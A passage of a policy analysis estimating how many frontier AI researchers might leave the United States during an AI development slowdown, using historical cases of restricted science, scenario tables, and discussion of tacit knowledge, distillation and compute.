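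The UAE could afford to hire frontier researchers. Matching a San Francisco pay package in Abu Dhabi would cost $1.2 million a year per researcher, or $360 million a year for 300 of them. Abu Dhabi's MGX co-led a $30 billion funding round for Anthropic. Finding 300 people willing to go would be much harder, given that the Gulf hasn't yet attracted any of the labs' well-known researchers.

The UAE's first place also depends on the April deadline. If Washington stopped new shipments before G42 had received most of its chips, Abu Dhabi might have room for only about 70 newcomers, enough to double the K2 team. Canada would then rank first, but it is one of the countries most likely to join a US-led slowdown.

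## What did scientists do when other fields were restricted?

Even if Abu Dhabi had room for 300 researchers, far fewer might want to go. Frontier AI has never had a long slowdown, so the best evidence on how researchers would respond comes from other fields. American stem-cell scientists lost some federal funding in 2001, Soviet scientists lost nearly all public funding after 1991, US prosecutors pursued scientists with Chinese connections from 2018, and the Trump administration began cutting US science in 2025.

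None of these governments made the research itself illegal, and none barred scientists from working for certain foreign employers, as the 2022 chip rule barred some Americans in China. The four cases are therefore better evidence about a slowdown that lets some employers continue than about a complete ban.

### Stem cells after 2001

On 9 August 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal money for human embryonic stem-cell research to existing cell lines. A line is a population of cells that labs keep growing from one embryo. Scientists could still create new lines with private money, but most basic biomedical research at US universities depends on federal grants. Bush had said that more than 60 lines would qualify. Five years later only 21 did, according to *Policy Considerations for States Supporting Stem Cell Research* (Levine, 2006).

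The best-known emigrant was Roger Pedersen, who left the University of California, San Francisco for Britain. He had decided to go before Bush announced the policy, because political uncertainty threatened his work. There is no good count of how many others followed him abroad.

The effect on research is clearer. Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, tracked how often later papers from the US and elsewhere cited the main stem-cell papers from before the policy. They compared this with citations to papers on RNA interference, a biological breakthrough of the same period that the policy didn't affect. US stem-cell output fell 35% to 40% below the expected level, mostly between 2001 and 2003, then recovered between 2004 and 2007.

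Researchers at elite universities recovered almost completely, apparently by finding other funders. The number of papers with foreign co-authors also fell less, so some Americans seem to have continued their work through partners in more permissive countries without moving there.

Others stayed in their field but did less work in it. Fred Gage of the Salk Institute in San Diego said "I'm limiting my effort in this field", according to The Scientist's *Bush and Science at Loggerheads*. Scientists who wanted to work with private money had to raise it and then set up a separate lab with its own staff and equipment.

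Some of the new money came from the states. In November 2004 Californians voted to spend $3 billion on stem-cell research over ten years, though lawsuits delayed the money. Levine's survey found that stem-cell scientists were more mobile than biomedical researchers in less controversial fields, especially those in states with restrictive policies, and that they strongly preferred permissive states. They were also unusually likely to have job offers from California, but the survey doesn't show how many accepted.

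An accord among the leading AI labs would leave researchers with similar options, since they could join a startup that hadn't signed, but a federal law would apply in every state. Furman and colleagues expect scientists to work around a limit when the field is exciting, other funding is available and they disagree with the reasons for the limit. Frontier AI meets the first two conditions but only partly the third, because more than 1,200 lab employees have asked the US government to help develop ways of pacing its development.

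### Soviet science after 1991

When the Soviet Union collapsed, scientists' pay fell sharply. The average Russian wage in 1993 was about $26 a month, and many scientists went unpaid for a time. They were also newly free to emigrate.

Ganguli (2012) writes in *Immigration & Ideas* that estimates of how many Russian scientists emigrated vary so much that they are "almost meaningless". She used publication records to identify 809 who moved to the United States between 1992 and 2002. Her related study, *Who Leaves and Who Stays?*, covers more than 15,000 scientists. If the 809 came from a group of about that size, roughly 5% moved to the United States in a decade. Others went to Israel or Europe, but even if the total share who emigrated was three times as high, more than 80% stayed.

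Many of those who stayed in Russia gave up research. By 1993 the number of researchers had fallen by 31% in industry and 35% in higher education, though only 6.5% in the prestigious Academy of Sciences. These declines include researchers who emigrated, but the Carnegie Endowment reported in 2002 that thousands had left science altogether.

Emigrants tended to be younger and more productive than those who stayed, and were more likely to be men, to come from Moscow and to have written papers with foreigners. Most scientists who have left Russia since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 also had foreign contacts, receiving invitations through colleagues abroad, according to Dimke and Meyer-Olimpieva (2025), in *Russian Scientists in the USA*. Many of the emigrants of the 1990s didn't plan to leave for good. *Post-Cold War Diaspora of Russian Particle Physicists* (2025) describes how fellowships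 and sabbaticals abroad gradually became permanent. A year's transfer to a US lab's London office could also become permanent.

Foreign money helped keep people in research. In 1993 the financier George Soros gave $500, about a year's salary, to each of more than 26,000 scientists who had published at least three papers in the previous five years. *Saving Soviet Science* (Ganguli, 2011) compares scientists who narrowly qualified with those who narrowly missed out. The grants more than doubled the publications of those near the cutoff and kept some from leaving science, particularly outside Moscow.

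The $500 grants seem to have discouraged emigration, but only in Moscow. A further $1,000 for the best scientists' teams seems to have made it easier for the team leaders to leave, probably because they stayed productive enough to interest foreign employers.

Western governments worried most about weapons scientists selling their skills to hostile states. In 1992 the United States, the European Community, Japan and Russia agreed to create the International Science and Technology Center in Moscow, which paid weapons scientists to do civilian research. Ganguli cites a 2002–2003 survey of Russian scientists suggesting that Western assistance programmes reduced the risk that scientists would work for hostile states or terrorists, though a survey is better evidence of their willingness to do such work than of whether they did it.

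The Moscow centre is a fairly close parallel to a lab moving its pretraining staff to safety research, because it gave scientists related work that its funders considered less dangerous. The wider collapse is a much looser parallel, because Soviet scientists had far stronger reasons to leave than well-paid AI researchers would, but less money to move with and fewer foreign employers who knew their work.

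### The China Initiative

The China Initiative, which ran until 2022, put scientists at risk of investigation but didn't halt a field of research. In a survey of 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent, 61% had thought about leaving the United States, but 89% wanted to contribute to US leadership in science and technology.

Actual departures rose. SCCEI's *Reverse Brain Drain?*, a summary of work by Yu Xie and colleagues, counts scientists with Chinese surnames who first published in the United States and later gave a foreign address. Their number rose from 900 in 2010 to 2,621 in 2021, with a 75% increase after the initiative began. The share who went to mainland China or Hong Kong rose from 48% to 67%.

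If the 75% compares 2021 with 2018, departures had been growing by about 7% a year before the initiative and grew by about 20% a year during it. On the old trend, around 1,800 people would have left in 2021, so at most about 800 of that year's departures were extra. Some of those may have had other causes, such as the pandemic or better offers from Chinese universities.

The summary doesn't include the number of scientists who could have left, but its other figures allow a rough upper limit on the departure rate. Students from China earned about 5,800 US science and engineering doctorates in 2020. If 80% of the graduates from ten classes of that size stayed, there would be about 46,000 of them, and the 2,621 scientists who left would be less than 6% of that number. The true rate was probably lower, because scientists from China had been settling in the United States for more than two decades.

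Counts like these depend heavily on the definition. A study reported by Physics World found that more than 4,500 Chinese researchers returned from the United States in 2017, about twice as many as in 2010. It counted people who first published in China, so it probably includes many visiting scholars who always planned to go home. The study also shows that returns were rising before the China Initiative.

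Many scientists stayed and adapted. Of those with federal grants, 45% wanted to avoid applying for more, mostly because they feared legal trouble over a mistake on a form. *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* includes interviews with 12 scientists, held after the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, investigated researchers' links with China. Most of the 12 had become reluctant to start or continue projects with Chinese institutions.

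The China Initiative gives some idea of what would happen if a slowdown brought security checks on Chinese staff. It is a poor guide to a halt in training, because most of the scientists it affected could carry on with their work.

### The US science cuts since 2025

In the first months of 2025, the US government cancelled or froze nearly $3 billion in research grants for about 3,800 projects. That March, Azoulay, Sadun and Scur surveyed 916 doctoral students and postdocs in biomedical labs for *Before the Exodus?* (2026). The share who said they were likely to stay in the United States was 21 percentage points lower than the share who remembered feeling that way six months earlier. The same gap for staying in academia was 22 points.

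Only 8.3% of the people they contacted gave complete answers. The researchers had recruited the labs for a study of management, so they hadn't selected people with grievances. Angry scientists may still have been more likely to reply, and people may have misremembered how they felt before the cuts. Azoulay and colleagues say it isn't yet known how many respondents will act on their intentions.

Nineteen months later there was still "no way to quantify the overall change across the nation", according to *Meet the researchers leaving the U.S. over Trump's funding cuts*, an Associated Press story in the Los Angeles Times. The story describes scientists who moved to Finland, Britain and Australia, and reports that physicists who earned US doctorates in 2025 left the country at the highest rate in 30 years. Many other scientists stayed and looked for new funders or jobs in industry.

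Partial counts suggest that scientists are leaving, but in modest numbers. In a survey of 1,000 NIH-funded researchers cited by ITIF (2026), a US think tank, 13% said their labs had lost people to other countries because of the funding changes. This is a share of labs, so a lab of ten that lost one postdoc would count. A CNN tally by McCarthy, Jiang and Xiong found at least 85 US-based scientists who had moved to Chinese institutions since the start of 2024, more than half of them in 2025. The 85 included more than half a dozen AI experts.

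These cuts stopped projects suddenly, as an AI slowdown would. But they affected universities and federal agencies, while the leading AI labs rely on investors and customers for funding.

### From thinking about it to going

Of the four cases, only the China Initiative has both a survey of intentions and a yearly count of departures. The yearly estimates for 2018 to 2021 add up to about 8,100 departures, or roughly 17% of the 46,000. That is well below the 61% who had considered leaving, and many of the 8,100 would have left without the initiative. The survey of machine-learning researchers by Zwetsloot and colleagues showed a similar gap.

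Part of the explanation is that scientists need a job offer to move, but not to consider moving. In a March 2025 Nature poll, about 1,200 people said they were thinking of leaving the United States. One European pilot programme, open to scientists from any country, will fund only hundreds, according to Scientific American's *Dozens of countries are trying to lure U.S. scientists abroad*.

If a poll taken two months into an AI slowdown found that half of lab staff were considering a move abroad, probably no more than about one in ten of those would go within a year, judging by the China Initiative figures. This is a rough estimate from a single case, and more might leave if the slowdown lasted.

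Young scientists seem to leave first. Soviet emigrants were younger than average, and junior faculty of Chinese descent were more likely than senior ones to consider moving abroad. Foreign-born scientists probably also move sooner than natives, but these four cases don't test that well. The Soviet emigrants were leaving their own country, and the China Initiative study included only people with Chinese surnames. The research on inventors and taxes, which found that foreigners responded far more strongly than natives, is better evidence.

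Scientists who leave may be doing well at home. The Soviet emigrants were unusually productive. Among Chinese scientists in the United States, the return rate of stronger performers rose by about three percentage points relative to that of weaker performers between 2003 and 2022, mainly because of chemists, according to SCCEI.

Most scientists in these cases first tried something less disruptive than emigrating, such as finding a new funder, changing topics or taking a job outside research. For a frontier AI researcher, the equivalents would be moving to safety work at the same lab or joining a nearby startup.

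### How AI is different

Frontier researchers' high pay makes them much more expensive to move or keep than scientists in other fields. Halley Froehlich, a marine scientist who left California for Helsinki, received about $3 million in funding for five years, which would cover the San Francisco researcher in the pay example for only 14 months. Soros's $500 grants to 26,000 people cost about $13 million, whereas paying 1,500 frontier researchers $2.5 million each for a year would cost $3.75 billion. The labs already pay on that scale, so they could probably afford to keep most of their staff through a short slowdown.

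Many of the scientists who lost public funding also moved to industry. Frontier AI researchers already work there, so they would not have that fallback if a law covered every large developer.

Researchers could move much faster in AI. University hiring often takes most of a year, while a technology company can make an offer within days. American stem-cell research took about three years to start recovering, and an AI lab that took that long to find a way around a limit could fall several model generations behind. A researcher who expected a long halt would therefore have more reason to leave early. Studies based on publications might not show the departures until years later, if at all.

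AI researchers would find it harder than stem-cell scientists did to continue their work after leaving, because they need so much compute. A stem-cell scientist could set up a second lab with private money or collaborate with a team in Britain. Few outside employers have a large enough cluster for frontier AI research, and OpenAI's researchers can't share unpublished training methods with a lab in Paris without breaking their contracts. California's stem-cell programme promised about $300 million a year, a huge sum for that field. At $2.50 per chip-hour, that would be enough to rent about 13,700 H100s year-round, roughly the number of chips in Mistral's first data centre.

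## How many might move, and how much would they carry with them?

Most American stem-cell scientists and most Soviet scientists stayed in their countries, but neither case gives a number for how many AI researchers would move. We can make a rough estimate by multiplying the number of researchers at the slowed labs, the share who lose their usual work, the chance that each of them leaves in a given year, and the share of leavers who go to each destination. Some of these inputs are guesses.

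### A normal year

| Input | Value | Measured or assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier researchers at the five leading US labs | 3,000 | Assumed |
| Share of Chinese origin | 35% | Assumed |
| Chinese-origin researchers who go to China each year | 1.8% | Measured among 100 NeurIPS authors, 2019–2025 |
| Chinese-origin researchers who go to other countries each year | 0.5% | Measured in the same group, but from only three people |
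| Other researchers who leave the US each year | 1% | Assumed |
| Researchers who leave their lab each year, for any destination | 15% | Assumed, from measured rates of about 11% to 20% among recruits at four labs |

A total of 3,000 frontier researchers means about 600 at each lab. Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions* puts the technical share of Anthropic's 5,300 employees at 56%, or about 3,000 people, so 600 frontier researchers would be about one in five of its technical staff. OpenAI had 4,500 employees in March and reportedly planned to have 8,000 by the end of the year (The Decoder's *OpenAI plans to nearly double its workforce by 2026*).

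The assumed Chinese-origin share lies between two figures for researchers at US institutions generally: 27% in 2019 (Sheehan and Zhuang) and 38% in 2022 (KrASIA).

With these inputs, the labs have 1,050 Chinese-origin researchers, and about 19 of them go to China in a normal year. Another 25 people or so go to other countries. At 15% turnover, 450 people leave their lab each year, so roughly 405 take another American job or leave AI. If the rate of moves to China tripled, about 57 researchers would go there each year.

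### Three slowdowns

The next table applies the same method to a two-month pause at one lab, a two-year legal limit on the largest developers, and a two-year limit that also stops US persons from doing frontier work abroad. Every input in the first three rows is an assumption. The last row is based on the assumption that people keep leaving for American jobs, or leaving AI, at the usual rate.

| | Two-month pause at one lab | Two-year legal limit | Two-year limit that also binds US persons |
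|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers at the slowed labs | 600 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Share whose work stops | 50% | 70% | 70% |
| Their rate of leaving the US | Doubles | Triples | Triples, before the rule deters anyone |
| Go to China | 1 | 90 | 55 |
| Go to other countries | 1 | 120 | 70 |
| Take other US jobs or leave AI | 14 | 810 | 810 |

Two people would leave the country during the short pause, and at least one of them would probably have gone anyway.

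Under the two-year legal limit, about 210 people would leave the United States, compared with about 87 in two normal years. The extra 120 or so are 4% of the researchers. Tripling the departure rate is a bigger change than the 75% rise in departures during the China Initiative, but most of the scientists could continue their work during the Initiative.

We can check whether tripling is reasonable by estimating how many moves between labs a limit would block. If 60% of the people who leave a lab normally join a rival, as at Google DeepMind, a limit on all five labs would block about 270 such moves a year. The tripled rate sends about 60 extra people abroad each year, which would mean that slightly more than a fifth of the blocked researchers emigrated and the others stayed or joined startups. That share seems high but possible.

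The third scenario assumes that half of those who would otherwise go are citizens or green-card holders, and that the rule deters four in five of them. But the rule could also prompt some researchers on H-1B visas to leave before they got a green card, to avoid coming under it permanently. If the departure rate among visa holders whose work had stopped rose to five times normal instead of three, about 80 people would go to China, and most of the rule's benefit would disappear.

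### The input that matters most

Changing one input at a time shows how much each one affects the figure of 90 people going to China under the two-year legal limit.

| Input | Range tried | People who go to China in two years |
|---|---|---|
| Departure rate among people whose work stops | Normal to ten times normal | 40 to 280 |
| Number of frontier researchers | 1,500 to 6,000 | 45 to 180 |
| Normal yearly rate of going to China | 0.9% to 3.1% | 45 to 155 |
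| Chinese-origin share | 15% to 50% | 40 to 130 |
| Share whose work stops | 30% to 100% | 60 to 115 |

How people respond when their work stops matters most, but it is the input with the least evidence because the 2026 pauses ended too soon to show how they would respond. At ten times the normal rate, 18% of these researchers would leave for China each year. TechRepublic's figures show OpenAI recruits leaving for any employer at about the same rate, so the estimate of 280 is probably too high. It also ignores that the pool shrinks as people leave, which would lower it to about 250.

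The estimate ranges from four people in two years, with every input at its lowest value, to about 1,600, with every input at its highest. A dozen Chinese companies with pretraining budgets could not usefully employ nearly that many. Neither extreme is likely, because the guesses would all have to be wrong in the same direction.

### What a mover knows

A large training run can go wrong in ways that papers don't describe. The model's error rate may suddenly jump, and someone has to decide whether to wait, skip some data or return to an earlier saved version. One failing chip can hold up thousands of others. A change that improves a small model may do nothing for a large one. People who have worked on several runs get better at recognising these problems and remember which promising ideas failed, but little of this tacit knowledge is written down.

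Researchers who know what failed at their old lab can save a new one computing power. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) explains that AI labs use most of their compute for experiments, and that the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu also use much more for experiments than for final training runs. If a lab uses three-quarters of its compute for experiments, and a few experienced hires let it skip a third of them, it could do with 75 chips what used to take 100, which is equivalent to having a third more chips. That would be an excellent return on a few salaries, but it would only narrow the 16-fold compute gap with the leading US labs to the equivalent of 12-fold.

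Some of this knowledge goes out of date quickly. Epoch AI's examples include AlphaFold 2, which a small academic team nearly reproduced within seven months despite limited public information. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several labs followed within months, sometimes with several times less training compute. Judgement about which ideas deserve a large training run probably stays useful longer than any particular method.

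If the labs halted training, researchers' knowledge would go out of date more slowly. Someone who left OpenAI a year after training stopped would still know about its most advanced run. But experience with particular hardware might not transfer. DeepSeek is moving to Huawei's chips and rewriting its software for them, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Years spent fixing problems on Nvidia clusters would therefore be less useful there.

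A few leaders may matter more than the total number who move, because most people at a big lab know one part of a training run well. Leaders have seen how data, training and testing fit together, and they can recruit former colleagues. Of the ten researchers in Sheehan and Zhuang's group who went to China, two founded startups and two took leadership roles at large technology companies. If the 90 people in the two-year scenario divided up the same way, about 36 would take such roles, though China may not have that many leadership posts open.

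It's easy to overstate how much these people's success owes to the knowledge they brought with them. Yang Zhilin founded Moonshot four years after going home, when any American training secrets he knew would have been badly out of date. His own ability and the people he could hire in Beijing probably explain much more of Moonshot's success.

### Returning scientists and their colleagues

The best measurement of what returnees add comes from other sciences. *Brain Circulation and Knowledge Creation*, a 2026 working paper by Ru, Tang, Yeung and Zhou, is the source of the count of returning scientists in elite journals and draws on more than 600,000 papers from 2003 to 2022. According to SCCEI's summary, it infers ethnicity from names and counts ethnically Chinese scientists as returnees when their affiliation changes from a foreign institution to one in China. It scores each scientist by citations,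 adjusted for the number of co-authors and compared with others who published in the same year.

The gains from working with a returnee may simply come from having an international collaborator. To test this, Ru and colleagues looked at scientists in China who already had co-authors abroad before first writing a paper with a returnee. These scientists' scores rose about 8% in the year of that paper and were about 15% higher three years later.

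The study also covered scientists who had never worked with a returnee or anyone abroad. For them, one more returnee at a typical institution was associated with scores about 17% higher, even after adjusting for the institution's existing quality. This is weaker evidence of cause and effect, because a university that attracts returnees may also be buying better equipment and hiring more people. It would also be surprising if having a returnee at the same institution helped as much as working with one, although the two groups started from different levels.

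If the 15% meant 15% more useful work, a returnee with 20 close colleagues would add the work of three extra researchers, on top of their own. The gain could be bigger in an AI lab, because a returnee could also teach unpublished methods. It could also be smaller, since part of what the scientists learned may have been how to get into elite journals, which wouldn't help a lab train models. The gains also varied by field. They were strong in chemistry and physics but weak or absent in the life sciences.

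CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, argues that a "reverse brain drain" may not be in China's interest, because China can benefit from Chinese scientists working abroad. That is less true of frontier AI, because the labs' contracts require researchers to keep unpublished methods secret.

### Chips and automated research

A researcher who leaves also loses access to a great deal of compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI has the equivalent of about 1.7 million Nvidia H100s, and that Anthropic probably had more than a million at the end of 2025. Divided among 600 researchers, OpenAI's compute would come to about 2,800 H100s each, though its customers use much of it. Chinese labs are short of compute and can't easily buy more, partly because the six leading ones together earn only about a tenth as much as OpenAI and Anthropic, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American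 chips*.

Compute matters even more when AI does part of the research. By August 2026, Anthropic's agents were working about six times as many hours as the employees who directed them, and 19 times as many in its research groups, Financial Express reports. Mint reports that Claude wrote 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September. These are Anthropic's own figures from when it was preparing to sell shares, and neither hours nor lines of code measure how much the research advanced.

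Still, the 19 hours give an idea of what a mover might lose. If an hour of an agent's work were worth a tenth of a person's, a researcher and their agents would together do the work of 2.9 people. At a lab that could run only a quarter as many agents, the same researcher would do the work of about 1.5 people. The loss would be larger if the agents there were also worse.

Automation reduces some people's value more than others'. Junior people have fallen from 27% to 9% of Anthropic's technical hires, and about a third of its machine-learning managers said they were hiring less because of AI. Agents seem to replace routine engineering first, which leaves people to decide what to try and whether to believe the results. A rival would therefore gain less from hiring 50 recent graduates than it once would have, and perhaps more from hiring two or three research leaders.

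Those leaders would also know how to automate research. Researchers at Chinese labs have suggested that AI systems able to build their own successors may need sophisticated infrastructure that labs relying on copying won't have, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. Someone who had built such a system in San Francisco could help those labs build another. If a US slowdown restricted automated research but China allowed it, that person would also have a professional reason to go.

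### Less to copy

Chinese labs gain a lot by following American ones, mainly through distillation, which means training one model on another's output. In one experiment, a small DeepSeek model scored 45.8% on a maths test, up from 14.6%, after training on 800,000 examples from the company's strongest model. Anthropic reported in September that five Chinese firms had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months.

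The Institute for Progress, cited by ChinaTalk, estimates from past growth in capabilities with compute that the American advantage in chips should produce a lead of about 13 months, and that distillation cuts that lead by about six and a half months. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft similarly told Hindustan Times that the gap could almost double without distillation. ChinaTalk suspects that Chinese labs gain a little more than this from following American labs, because they can also wait a few months and buy the same training data and practice tasks much more cheaply.

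In a slowdown, once Chinese labs had matched the last American release, the main advances left for them to learn from would be unpublished. They could get these by stealing them or by hiring people who knew them, so each researcher who moved to a Chinese lab would probably be worth more to it than today, even if few people moved. This inference depends on US labs still having useful secrets after they stop their largest training runs.

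So far, researchers who moved don't seem to have done much to close China's gap with the US. Based on compute and distillation alone, the expected lag is about six and a half months, and the measured average is seven, according to Epoch AI. That leaves very little for hiring to explain, although both figures are rough and the measured gap has ranged from four to 14 months. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that most advances in one country spread quickly to the other. If so, a researcher who moves mainly gives the new employer knowledge it would have gained within months.

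People also disagree about how much Chinese labs depend on copying. Nathan Lambert, in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, examined the uses of Claude that Anthropic had disclosed and judged their impact "very mixed". Interconnected, a technology blog, argues that labs inside large Chinese companies need distillation less than startups do, because they can draw on data from the rest of the business. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, has told his staff not to distill other companies' models. He accepts that ByteDance is falling behind as a result, but thinks copying would never let it overtake the American labs.

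A lab that doesn't copy American models would lose less if American releases slowed down. It might still want researchers from US labs, as ByteDance's hiring of Wu Yonghui suggests.

Chinese labs also look to American ones for direction. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* credits Chinese labs with important inventions, including DeepSeek's method for making a model's attention to earlier text more efficient, but says most of their innovations go into products that imitate American ones. A source told its author that without ChatGPT, DeepSeek would probably be working on self-driving cars. In a long slowdown, a senior researcher from OpenAI could tell a Chinese company which lines of research had looked most promising before it began, and that advice would be useful even if the researcher never wrote any code there.

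The new employer would still need chips to act on a researcher's advice. Tom's Hardware reports that the gap between US and Chinese labs could widen to nine months as Washington restricts the rental of advanced chips in Asia and US labs make distillation harder. Zhipu has reportedly delayed releases because it can't get enough of those chips, so a pretraining expert who joined it now might spend much of the first year waiting to run experiments.
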